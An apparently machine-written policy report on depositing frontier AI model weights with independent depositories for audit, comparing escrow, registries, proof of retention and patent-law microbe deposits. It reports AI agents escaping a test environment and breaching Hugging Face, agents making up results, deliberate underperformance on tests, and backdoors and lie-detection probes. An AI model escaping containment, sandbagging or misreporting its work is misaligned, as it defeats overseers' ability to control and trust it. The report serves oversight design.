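# Depositing frontier AI model weights with trusted institutions for independent audit

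## What it means to deposit model weights

Depositing model weights means placing a copy of a trained AI model with an institution independent of the company that built it, under fixed rules on storage and access. Some proposals for overseeing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include this step so that outside auditors can examine a model without relying on its developer. The nearest precedent comes from patent law. Since the mid-twentieth century, inventors whose work depends on a rare microbe have sent samples to a culture collection, a laboratory that keeps living strains and supplies them to others. A 1977 treaty made the practice international.

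Inventors deposit a microbe so that the public can eventually obtain it, because they must disclose their invention in return for a patent. A developer, however, would deposit a model so that a few authorised people could inspect it while it stayed secret from everyone else. A patent rule that opens deposits to the public could therefore do real damage if a regulator copied it for AI.

### Weights, checkpoints and training records

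A large language model is a neural network: a very long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as the next word of an answer. Programmers fix the layout of the calculation in advance. They do not fix the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies whatever passes through it. A single unit takes in several numbers, x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products and puts the total through a simple function g:

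y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The largest models contain hundreds of billions of weights or more, which start as random numbers. A training program runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the developer stops the run. The trained weights determine how the model responds, and anyone who has them and the matching code can run it.

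A frontier model's weights take great effort to produce, but they can fit on an ordinary hard drive. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place, so a theft can easily go unnoticed.

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, partly so that they can resume after a crash. Developers normally make the model that customers use by training a late checkpoint further, for instance to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so "the model" can mean any of several files. Checkpoints are part of the training records, along with the data lists, code, settings and logs that show how the developer made the model. An auditor can study a model's behaviour using the weights and the code that runs them, but needs the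 training records to check the developer's account of where that behaviour came from.

### Why a written description falls short

Few organisations could pay to train a frontier model from its published architecture, full training data and settings, and one that did would almost certainly end up with different weights. The random starting numbers would differ, and the order of the examples might too. Even with both fixed, rounding can change the result. Computers round the results of sums, so the order of addition matters: in standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order, and the tiny differences build up over a long run. Engineers can suppress much of this variation if they also match the hardware and software, though doing so slows training somewhat.

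The rival's model would probably resemble the original on average, but it might well differ in the rare behaviour that an auditor most wants to find.

A written description does not help much with inspection either. In *Disclosing the undisclosable* (2026), the law firm Sterne Kessler wrote that an inventor can describe a traditional electronic invention by its circuits and switches, but "you often cannot explain why a neural network produces a particular output." The firm saw a direct tension with the US patent statute, which requires an applicant to describe an invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it. A developer can describe only what its own staff have tested and noticed, so somebody has to run the model to learn how it responds in cases they did not try.

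### Deposits and the alternatives

The depositor is the party that hands over the material, here usually the developer. The depository is the institution that stores the material and gives access to it. An escrow is a deposit that the depository may open to others only when agreed conditions are met. Business customers already use escrow for software. The supplier leaves its source code with an agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. For an AI model, the condition might be a regulator's order or a serious accident.

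A body that this report calls the certifying authority must then decide whether a requester is entitled to access. It is separate from the depository so that the people who guard the copy do not also decide who may use it. The auditor is the independent person or organisation that examines the model and reports on it.

Three other arrangements also give outsiders some knowledge of a model, and people sometimes confuse them with a deposit.

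| Arrangement | What leaves the developer | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | Facts about the model, perhaps with a hash | Learn that the model exists; with a hash, check whether a file produced later is the same one |
| Queries over the internet | Only the model's answers | Send inputs and read outputs, through whatever filters the developer applies |
| Deposit | One copy, under the depository's control | Run the model and examine its weights, within the access rules |
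| Published weights | As many copies as people care to download | Anything, and so can everyone else |

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A registry can hold a hash of a model's weights at almost no risk because it reveals nothing useful about how the model behaves, but an auditor cannot use it to test the model for dangerous abilities.

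An auditor with query access still depends on the developer, who chooses which version of the model answers, can replace it overnight, and can usually read the questions, so the inspection is not independent. Publishing the weights removes that dependence but permanently ends their secrecy, because nobody can recall copies that strangers have already downloaded.

### How patent law came to accept deposits

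Patent applicants have to disclose their inventions, and for most inventions words and drawings are enough. Schneider (1984), in *Microorganisms and the Patent Office*, traced the exceptions to the antibiotics of the 1940s and 1950s, which inventors often made with new and rare microbes. These microbes came from screening soil, or from exposing a known strain to radiation or chemicals and seeing what resulted. Even with an exact description of the procedure, nobody else could count on getting the same organism. The US Patent Office therefore told inventors to put samples in depositories open to the public. Training a neural network is somewhat similar, in that others may not get the same weights by following a description of the procedure.

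The question reached the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals (C.C.P.A.), then the US appeal court for patent applications, in a dispute over two antibiotics, sparsogenin and sparsogenin A. The inventors had discovered the *Streptomyces* microbe that produced both. About three months before they applied for a patent in October 1961, they sent two cultures to the US Department of Agriculture's collection in Peoria, Illinois, and asked the curator by letter to withhold the microbe from others until a patent was issued. The curator agreed, with an exception for anyone the inventors' company authorised in writing. The Patent Office's appeal board rejected the application because, in its view, a culture that outsiders could get only with the applicant's permission was not available to the public.

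In the C.C.P.A.'s *Application of Alexander D. Argoudelis* (1970), which lawyers cite as *In re Argoudelis*, the judges reversed that decision. They accepted that a written description could not give anyone the microbe, because an inventor could at most describe how to search the soil again, and that search might take a very long time or fail. But they held that the deposit made up for this, and that the public did not need access to it on the filing date, because applicants in other fields need not disclose anything to the public until their patents issue. In response to the concern that the culture might be lost, they noted that a government department ran the collection, that it had a contractual duty to keep the culture and supply samples, and that nothing suggested the microbe would deteriorate.

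By then the collection had held the culture on restricted terms for about nine years, and this period is the part of the case most like an audit deposit. The curator gave access only if the company authorized it in writing, the Commissioner of Patents gave an assurance that the patent office needed it, or the office's rules provided for it. The Commissioner thus acted roughly as a certifying authority. In a concurring opinion, Judge Baldwin wrote that an adequate disclosure is required at filing not only to teach the public but also to prove that the invention was complete on that day. This second reason applies to AI with little change, since a dated deposit can show which model a developer had on a given day. The public release that followed a patent grant has no counterpart in an audit deposit.

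Based on the ruling, the Patent Office set standing conditions for deposits, which the Federal Circuit quoted in *In Re Robert L. Lundak* (1985). An applicant had to deposit the culture by the filing date in a depository that would keep it permanently, and the public had to have ready access once a patent was granted.

Not every living invention needs a deposit. The Federal Circuit's *Amgen, Inc. v. Chugai Pharmaceutical Co.* (1991) concerned erythropoietin, a protein that stimulates the production of red blood cells. Amgen made it in hamster cells carrying the human gene, and its patent described how to prepare those cells. A competitor, Genetics Institute, argued that Amgen should also have deposited the cells, because US law obliged inventors to disclose the best way they knew of carrying out an invention. The court disagreed because Amgen had started from generally available cells, and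 a skilled person could follow the written steps without undue experimentation.

The trial court had found that "no scientist could ever duplicate exactly the best mode used by Amgen", though skilled people could make cells with similar output. The appeal judges considered that enough, because the law required adequate disclosure, not a guarantee of a perfect copy. Genetics Institute took its objection to the Supreme Court. According to the Pink Sheet's *Amgen EPO patent decision has led to biotech patent filings*, it argued that companies were now leaving cell-line information out of their applications and that this secrecy could hold back further advances. The Court declined to hear the case.

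An AI developer could borrow Amgen's argument and say that its code, data and settings would let a competent team train a model with similar scores. An auditor should not accept this argument, even though a patent examiner might, because the audit concerns one particular model. If somebody had tampered with that model's training so that it behaved differently for certain users, an auditor could examine a similar model for months and never find out. There is therefore still a case for depositing the weights for audit, even where a patent applicant could do without a deposit.

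### The Budapest Treaty

Before 1977, an inventor seeking patents in ten countries might have had to deposit the same microbe ten times. The Budapest Treaty ended this by requiring member states that allow or require deposits for patent purposes to recognise a deposit made with any international depositary authority, according to the *Summary of the Budapest Treaty* by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that administers it. These authorities are culture collections whose home governments have assured WIPO that they meet the treaty's requirements. Member states must accept the date of the deposit and the fact that a sample came from it, according to WIPO's *Budapest System*. In practice, the system also takes cells, fungi and plasmids, which are small loops of DNA. The treaty took effect for its first five members on 19 August 1980, according to Overheid.nl's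 *Budapest Treaty on the International Recognition of the Deposit of Microorganisms*. A WIPO (2025) membership list has 92 states, including Brazil, which joined in January 2026. On 24 February 2026 there were 53 depositary authorities in 28 countries, seven of them in the United Kingdom. The authorities report how many deposits they receive and how many samples they send out, and WIPO released the 2024 figures in September 2025.

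### WIPO's question about AI

In December 2019, WIPO published a draft list of questions that AI raises for intellectual property and asked for comments. One question was whether a deposit system for algorithms, similar to the one for microorganisms, would be useful. After more than 250 submissions, the revised list, *Intellectual Property policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2020, updated 2026), replaced algorithms with "AI applications or training data" in that question. The new wording fits the problem better, because a programmer can write out an algorithm in full but has to hand over the trained model or dataset itself. WIPO did not answer the question because it wanted to stay neutral, and it left its text unchanged where submissions conflicted.

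Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on intellectual property policy, did answer the draft. Asked whether disclosing the initial algorithm is enough when the algorithm changes with access to data, it wrote "Obviously not." On the deposit system, it replied "Somewhat, assuming it is accessible." That condition makes sense for a patent, which is meant to disclose the invention, but a developer depositing an unreleased model for audit would want access tightly restricted.

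Practising patent attorneys have mostly discussed training data. In Mondaq's *Training data in patent specifications*, the firm Boult Wade Tennant mentioned that others had suggested a deposit system for private datasets, modelled on the Budapest system. The firm saw less of a problem with public datasets, which an applicant can name. Part of the pressure came from a European Patent Office appeal decision, T 0161/18, in which an application involving a neural network for calculating how much blood the heart pumps failed partly because it did not disclose suitable training data. epi Information's *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data* discussed the decision alongside a 2018 statement in which the world's five largest patent offices said that an applicant could meet the disclosure rule by, for example, explaining how the model was trained and providing the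 data.

Patent attorneys at Maucher Jenkins reported that the much stricter demands some observers expected after T 0161/18 did not seem to have arrived. They had seen no requirement that applicants file their training data, "let alone" an open-weights version of the trained model.

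## Deciding whether an audit needs a deposited copy

Every deposit creates another copy that somebody could steal, so a regulator should ask for one only when an auditor cannot get the answer more safely. That depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Most audits of a model ask one or more of these questions:

- How does the model behave, and will it help with dangerous requests?
- What happens inside the network while it answers?
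- What could it do after some further training?
- What went wrong in a particular incident?
- Has the developer changed the model since the last audit?
- Does an old model still exist?

### What each question requires

An auditor can test a model's behaviour by sending queries and reading the answers, provided the developer turns off the filters around the model on request and keeps the same version running. Deeper access may add little. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's work. They varied the probes' size, how much of a model they could see and how many queries they could use. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which can run from 0 to 1. With reasonably large probes, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to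 0.10, while seeing the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it without seeing the internals.

Lies are harder to spot from outputs alone, and auditors benefit from seeing activations, the numbers that a network's units produce and that, unlike weights, change with every input. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to tell lies from honest replies in four language models whose weights are public. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on 3,000 replies without activations scored 0.90 on average. With activations from one layer, probes scored 0.92 after training on only 100 replies and 0.98 after training on 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing. The probes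 did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training. Even with full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Activations therefore help an auditor who knows what kind of lie to look for, but they do not yet provide a general lie detector.

In another of their experiments, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only the final yes-or-no prediction detected this no better than chance, however many queries they used. They improved when given the raw score behind the prediction, and improved again with activations. The models were tiny, with five input numbers each, so we probably can't infer much about frontier models from the size of the gains. The fraud is still relevant, because a developer that runs the model for the auditor also supplies the activations. An auditor who runs a deposited copy can compute the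 activations independently, without trusting the developer to supply those for the right input.

Fine-tuning, or further training, shows what a model could do if someone else modified it. A thief might train away its refusals, and a model that does badly on a test, deliberately or not, may do much better after a little fine-tuning. Auditors can run these tests on the developer's machines if the developer lets them, but the developer may then see their training examples and test questions, and could prepare its next model for them.

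After an incident, investigators need the exact version of the model that was running, which the developer may since have replaced, along with its logs, instructions and tools. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has since called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. By then METR had recorded 44 cases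 in which major developers' agents had gone against what users wanted, escaped from tests or made up results.

The last two questions are easier. An auditor can detect a change by comparing hashes of the old and new files or, less reliably, by repeating a set of queries and comparing the answers. A developer can prove that an old model exists without showing it to anyone.

Examining activations, fine-tuning the model and investigating most incidents require loading the weights on a machine where the auditor chooses what to run. That machine can belong to the developer. A deposit becomes useful when the auditor cannot rely on the developer to keep the right file, load it and not interfere with the audit.

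### Escrow proposals

An escrowed file is weak evidence unless outsiders can connect it to the product people used. In one design from 2026, the developer makes this connection by publishing a hash of each version it deploys as part of the model's name. It runs its safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator and can prove which program it ran. The environment records the complete transcripts. The developer then escrows a file with the same hash as the deployed model, and the escrow agent releases it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models have overtaken the escrowed model on every risk that evaluators track. Anyone can then check the hash, rerun the tests and see whether the developer was honest about the results it published.

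A developer that expects this check has good reason to report its tests accurately. But the check may come years after people relied on the results. Somebody also has to judge when the model has become safe to release, and a mistaken release could not be undone. Exact replay requires the model to give the same output to the same input every time, which takes closely matched hardware and software. The hash covers only the model file, but filters, instructions and connected tools also affect what users experience.

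Draft treaties contain a more direct form of deposit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. For runs that need approval, Article IV would require the state to give checkpoints, including the final trained model, to the coalition's technical body on request.

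The same article has much stricter rules for training data. Staff of the technical body get supervised, logged access with protections against duplication, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the training facility. The rules for checkpoints are less detailed: the technical body must "maintain robust security practices", and the specifics of monitoring are left to an unwritten annex. The technical body must also share information about declared runs with the United States and China, but the article does not specify whether this includes weights. These gaps would be more serious for frontier models, but the treaty would prohibit new ones. As Scher and colleagues note, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. The treaty therefore provides a precedent for handing over weights on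 request, but only for models that its drafters consider fairly harmless.

Rival states might be more willing to put weights in a building that both have checked. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues proposed a mutually verified data centre that runs computations without exposing either side's secrets, along with special verification hardware in ordinary data centres. They thought this could be possible within a few years of serious effort.

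*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one such check. The developer supplies a record of how it trained the model, and staff rerun a small section of that record in the trusted data centre. They check that it produces the expected pieces of the weights and report the result without revealing details of the model. The weights would be in the building only during the check, so this is closer to a supervised visit than to a deposit. The chance of leaks must still be very low. Since the two sides are unlikely to trust existing chips, the paper suggests limiting how much information can leave the building and using staff who have little outside contact. It estimates that the check could be feasible in one to six years. Even a successful check might not establish how the model was trained, because a different training record might lead to the same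 weights.

### Registries, analog models and mathematical proofs

Other proposals avoid giving anyone the full model. In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues recommended that national governments keep a database of frontier models. Developers would register a model before deploying it and check the entry twice a year. They would report its size, the computing power and data used in training, a general description of its architecture, its test results and the security around it. Companies that use frontier models would have to confirm that those models are registered, and developers that failed to comply would pay a fine based on annual turnover.

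A registry helps a regulator identify which models exist and who is responsible for them, but it gives an auditor only the developer's own description, which may be six months old. Developers could also limit their updates to the most capable models in each family, so a weaker version with fewer safeguards might go unnoticed. A hash of every deployed version would make the registry much more useful for audits, but McKernon and colleagues did not recommend including one.

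In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) would instead require each frontier developer to publish a small "analog" of its model. The developer would train the analog on the same data and objectives as the large model, then train it further to imitate that model. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights as the large model, and the developer would release it one to three months after the large model. They estimated that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000, roughly a thousandth of a frontier training budget.

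They base their case on evidence that findings carry over from small models to large ones. In one experiment they cite, researchers found a direction in a small model's activations that suppressed a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. They translated it for use in models several times larger, and the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. Another group moved similar directions from models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. The proposal needs findings to carry over across a much larger difference in size, since a model with 0.5% to 5% of the weights is 20 to 200 times smaller than the original.

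Even if the methods do carry over, an analog, like a retrained copy, is a different model from the one being audited. Researchers could use it to prepare for audits by developing tools for finding backdoors, but an auditor would still have to apply those tools to the large model.

Cryptography can let an auditor check the large model itself without seeing it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the developer publishes commitments, fingerprints that bind it to a particular dataset and set of weights. The developer also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that training on the dataset produced the weights but reveals neither. An auditor can then ask for a calculation, such as a check for a copyrighted work in the training data. The developer runs it privately and returns the answer with another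 proof.

This method would remove much of the need to trust the developer, but only for questions that the auditor can write as a calculation. It does not hide the model's architecture. As of early 2025, it still required an enormous amount of computation, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). An open-ended investigation, in which each answer suggests a new test, would require especially large amounts.

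### Proof of retention

An auditor may need a model that its developer has retired and customers can no longer reach. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Outsiders can check such a promise through proof of retention, which asks the developer questions that only somebody with the whole file can answer. Asking for the file's hash is not enough, because a developer could delete the file and keep the hash.

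When the developer archives the model, it divides the file into many small blocks and computes a hash of each. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash is left. The developer enters this last hash, the fingerprint, in a public register. At intervals, say every month, an unpredictable public source of random numbers selects some of the blocks, and the developer must publish a short proof that it holds them and that they match the registered fingerprint. A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check this without seeing the blocks. If the developer could predict the selection, it could prepare its answers and then delete the file.

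Suppose a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing and each challenge selects *c* blocks at random. The chance that the developer escapes detection is about

(1 − *f*)ᶜ

If 1% of the file is missing and the challenge selects 460 blocks, the chance that none of them is missing is 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or just under 1%. The challenge could fail to detect smaller losses, so the developer first adds redundant data from which it can rebuild a few missing blocks. Storing a file of several terabytes costs perhaps a few hundred dollars a year, a trivial amount compared with the cost of training.

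This is safer than escrow against theft because nobody makes a new copy for thieves to target. Supporters call it strictly safer, but escrow protects better against loss. If the developer goes bankrupt or its archive burns down, the proofs stop and everyone learns that the file may be gone, but nobody else has a copy unless one was deposited.

The method also cannot show that the file is a model. A developer could register several terabytes of zeros and prove every month that it still had them. An auditor therefore has to visit once, preferably while the model is in use, to compute the fingerprint from the file, load the model from it and compare the model's answers with those of the deployed one. After that visit, the monthly proofs can run without the auditor, but they don't give anyone the right to run the model. That right has to come from a contract or a law.

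### The access evaluators have today

Most outside evaluators of frontier models can only send queries. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same public access as ordinary users, while a few had early or privileged access. Access to internals remained very limited. Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts and depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes funding. Companies often updated their systems after an evaluation without letting evaluators test them again.

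The survey also describes an arrangement between a visit and a deposit. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on evaluations inside trusted execution environments, where each side could keep its secrets from the other. They had tried this only on small systems not in commercial use.

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers of an audit how much confidence it deserves.

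| Level | Duration | Access to the model | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Most of what the company states | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals, with all safeguards removable | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
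| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, data and deployments, with tamper-evident logs | Little beyond well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

They called the costs very uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-1 was already practical in January 2026, and they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of that year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

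None of the four levels calls for a copy outside the company. A deposit could help with parts of AAL-2, such as repeating the company's own tests or looking for hidden abilities in a model. It could not by itself bring an audit up to AAL-3, because that level also covers staff, decisions, computing records and undisclosed models. A regulator that required only deposits would therefore leave most of the company unexamined.

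### What laws and voluntary schemes require

The EU AI Act contains the clearest power to examine a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it requested are not enough to check compliance, or to investigate serious risks at EU level. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a query interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations including refusing access. Article 92 might be broad enough for the Commission to request access to weights in a particular case, but the Act does not require developers to deposit a copy beforehand.

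Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Goyal and colleagues pointed out that the law defines these incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger a mandatory report.

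Neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to deposit weights. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and was the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

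The US government has also sought early access by agreement. In early August 2026 the Trump administration was close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviews before release, according to SmarterX, an AI education company relaying a report by The Information. Under the draft, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would have up to 30 days to examine the most capable models. Companies may face more pressure to take part than the word "voluntary" suggests. ARI wrote the same month that the administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. The ability to hold up a release would give the government considerable leverage to obtain access, at least until the model comes out.

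In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed a White House accord, each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Each also agreed to form an internal team by the same date to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and nothing fixes when the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract that gives its auditor very little access.

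### The case for a deposit, premise by premise

The argument for a deposit depends on four claims: developers could alter or delete evidence, they can withdraw access they control, a copy held by a neutral party solves both problems, and solving them is worth the added risk of theft.

A developer could alter or delete a model, but a registered hash would expose an altered file and proof of retention would expose a deleted one, without the need for a second copy. A regulator could punish either. Brundage and colleagues also recommended that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. These measures should deter most developers, but they cannot recover a deleted model. After a serious incident, fining the developer for the deletion would not help investigators learn why the model acted as it did. The risk of alteration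 or deletion therefore justifies a deposit mainly where the lost evidence would be irreplaceable.

The OpenAI investigation is good evidence for the claim about access, since the company withheld the most relevant model from the investigators. But a legislature able to compel a deposit could compel access instead, as the EU has done, and that is usually enough when the developer is solvent and within the regulator's reach. The case for a deposit is stronger when the developer has collapsed, operates abroad or fights the order in court for a year, because a deposit made in advance does not depend on the developer's cooperation when the auditor needs the model.

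The weakest of the four claims is that a neutral copy solves both problems. Brundage and colleagues described two ways in which an audit can describe a model accurately but still be wrong about the company. The first is configuration drift, in which the weights stay the same while the developer changes the instructions, filters, tools or rules that decide which model answers a user. A small change of this kind can make a safe product dangerous without leaving any trace in the deposited file. The second is portfolio blindness. Developers run many models at once, including internal versions and versions for particular customers, and an auditor might spend months on the best-behaved one.

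Depositing the surrounding software and settings would help with drift between the deposited copy and the deployed system, although somebody would have to keep them up to date. A deposit cannot reveal a model that the developer has not declared. Even a genuine and complete deposit is of little use unless the auditor has enough chips and skilled staff to run the model.

Whether a deposit is worth the risk depends on how likely theft is and how much damage it would do, both of which are worked out in the section on keeping the stored copy secure. A deposited copy adds risk for as long as it exists but is useful only when somebody opens it. It also does nothing to protect the developer's own copies, and Brundage and colleagues noted that thieves had already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. However, a depository can keep its copy encrypted and offline until an incident,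 whereas a developer has to keep its working copies connected to the machines that serve customers. A sealed copy is therefore much easier to justify than one that auditors use every week.

A sealed deposit is justified as a precaution against serious incidents and the collapse of a developer. Routine testing does not justify depositing every frontier model, because auditors with compulsory access to the models on the developer's machines could answer the same questions with fewer copies of the weights.

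### A decision rule

An auditor should start with the arrangement that exposes the weights least, and move to a deposited copy only if the audit's findings would otherwise depend on a developer who cannot or will not cooperate honestly.

| Audit question | Least intrusive arrangement that answers it | When to require a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model behave? | Queries to a version with a registered hash, with filters off on request | The developer withholds access and the regulator cannot compel it in time |
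| What happens inside it? | Supervised access to activations on the developer's machines or in a trusted execution environment | The auditor has reason to suspect false activations |
| What could it do after further training? | Fine-tuning in a closed environment on the developer's premises | The auditor's examples must stay secret and no environment can hide them from the developer |
| What went wrong in an incident? | A sealed copy of the version involved, with its logs and settings | At once, if the incident is serious, because the developer has an interest in the result |
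| Has the model changed? | A registered hash and repeated comparison with the deployed model | Not for this question alone |
| Does an old model still exist? | Proof of retention, after an auditor has checked the file once | The developer may fail, or the model is evidence in an open case |

Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to seal a copy of the main model, with its logs and settings, soon after the Hugging Face breach. The three researchers could still have worked at OpenAI's offices on its machines. If the company had refused to let them query the model, they could have asked to open the sealed copy.

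## Choosing and supervising the depository

A deposit is only as independent as the institution that keeps it. In the early 1970s, most countries that wanted inventors to deposit microorganisms told them to use a "recognised" culture collection but left the term vague. Bousfield's *Guide to the Deposit of Microorganisms under the Budapest Treaty* (2015) explains that some collections were so afraid of releasing a sample illegally that they gave the depositor almost complete control over who received one. An auditor could not work with a model depository that did the same, because the developer would still decide who saw the model.

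### How a collection gains and loses its status

The Budapest Treaty sets duties for a depository and requires a government to vouch that the depository will meet them. Article 6, in *Budapest Treaty Full Text*, requires a depository to have a continuous existence and suitable staff and facilities, and to be "impartial and objective". It must also observe the treaty's secrecy rules and serve every depositor on the same terms. Under the regulations that WIPO publishes, both government agencies and private companies can qualify.

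Under Article 7 of the Budapest Treaty, a culture collection becomes a recognised depository only if the government of the country where it operates, or a regional patent organisation, assures WIPO's Director General in writing that the collection meets the requirements and will continue to. The letter describes the collection's legal status, scientific standing, staff, facilities and fees. The Director General checks that the letter is complete and publishes it, and the status normally starts that day. Articles 6 to 8 do not provide for an inspection, so other countries rely on the assurance of a government that may own the collection.

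The regulations require depositories to keep microbes alive and uncontaminated and to minimise the risk of losing them, but the rule on facilities sets no standard for preventing theft. That suits material meant for eventual release. For model weights, however, theft is usually worse than loss, because the developer can often replace a lost copy. A government vouching for a weights depository would have to vouch above all for its security against theft, and other countries would want to check that security themselves.

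Article 8 allows two ways of ending the status. The government that gave the assurances can withdraw them, and must do so once they no longer hold. Any other member state can ask the treaty's assembly to remove the collection, but must first allow six months for the problem to be fixed. Removal takes two-thirds of the votes cast. The assembly considers the request six to eight months after WIPO circulates it, unless the Director General calls an earlier meeting to protect depositors. Its decision takes effect three months later. A collection that no longer meets the requirements could therefore keep its status for 15 to 17 months after the complaint. A thief with a fast connection could copy a frontier model in a few hours, so a regulator of weights depositories would need the power to suspend one the same day.

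Two collections withdrew as depositaries under the Budapest Treaty in the early 1990s. One was In Vitro International, a private company in Maryland that had held the status since 1983. In March 1991 the US government told WIPO that the company wanted to give up the role and that the government could no longer vouch for new deposits there. By 20 June all the existing deposits had moved to a larger collection, and WIPO's *Budapest Notification No. 99* (1991) ended the company's status that September. The company had been a depositary for about eight years, although the treaty requires deposits to be stored for at least 30.

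In the other case, East Germany vouched for a microorganism collection in Jena in 1989 and ceased to exist the following year. According to a 1992 WIPO notice, the united Germany merged the Jena collection into the Deutsche Sammlung von Mikroorganismen (DSM) in Braunschweig and withdrew East Germany's assurances. Any weights depository should have a named successor from its first day.

### How separate the depository must be

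The DSM's independence had already been disputed. In 1979 a biotechnology company in Braunschweig applied for a patent on a way of producing cell mass from *Methylomonas*, a bacterium that feeds on methanol. The application identified the bacterium by its DSM number. The company had run the DSM since the start of that year, as a unit in another city with its own staff and work. The company's only shareholders were West Germany and the state of Lower Saxony. In September 1981, almost two years after applying, it sent the bacterium to a second collection, in Aberdeen.

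In *Methylomonas* (1985), Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the refusal of the patent. The judges regarded a deposit as an exception to the duty to describe an invention in writing, justified only because the depository, like the Patent Office, is legally separate from the applicant and takes the material out of the applicant's control. A unit of the applicant's own company could not meet those conditions, however strictly the company separated its location, work and staff. A promise to the Patent Office to treat the unit as an outsider would not have helped, and public ownership made no difference. The Aberdeen deposit came too late because the disclosure had to be sufficient when the company applied.

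The ruling rested on the company's power to interfere with the culture, not on any mishandling. If an AI developer deposited its model weights with its own safety team, the deposit would fail for the same reason, even if the weights were kept behind a locked door under a strict policy. So would an audit copy stored by the government laboratory that trained the model.

Read literally, though, the German test is easy to pass, because a developer could set up a subsidiary, which is a separate legal person, and appoint its directors. The US rule is better on this point. For collections outside the Budapest system, the patent office's manual for examiners (MPEP 2405, *Acceptable Depository*) requires a depository to "exist independent of the control of the depositor". The manual explains that a depositor might otherwise alter the material by accident, tamper with it, or try to take back control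 once the patent has expired.

Even the US test might not cover a depository that several developers own together, or one that gets most of its money from a single developer. Joint owners could each lack control and still share an interest in making access slow and narrow. A regulator should therefore bar developers from owning the depository, choosing its directors or paying it directly.

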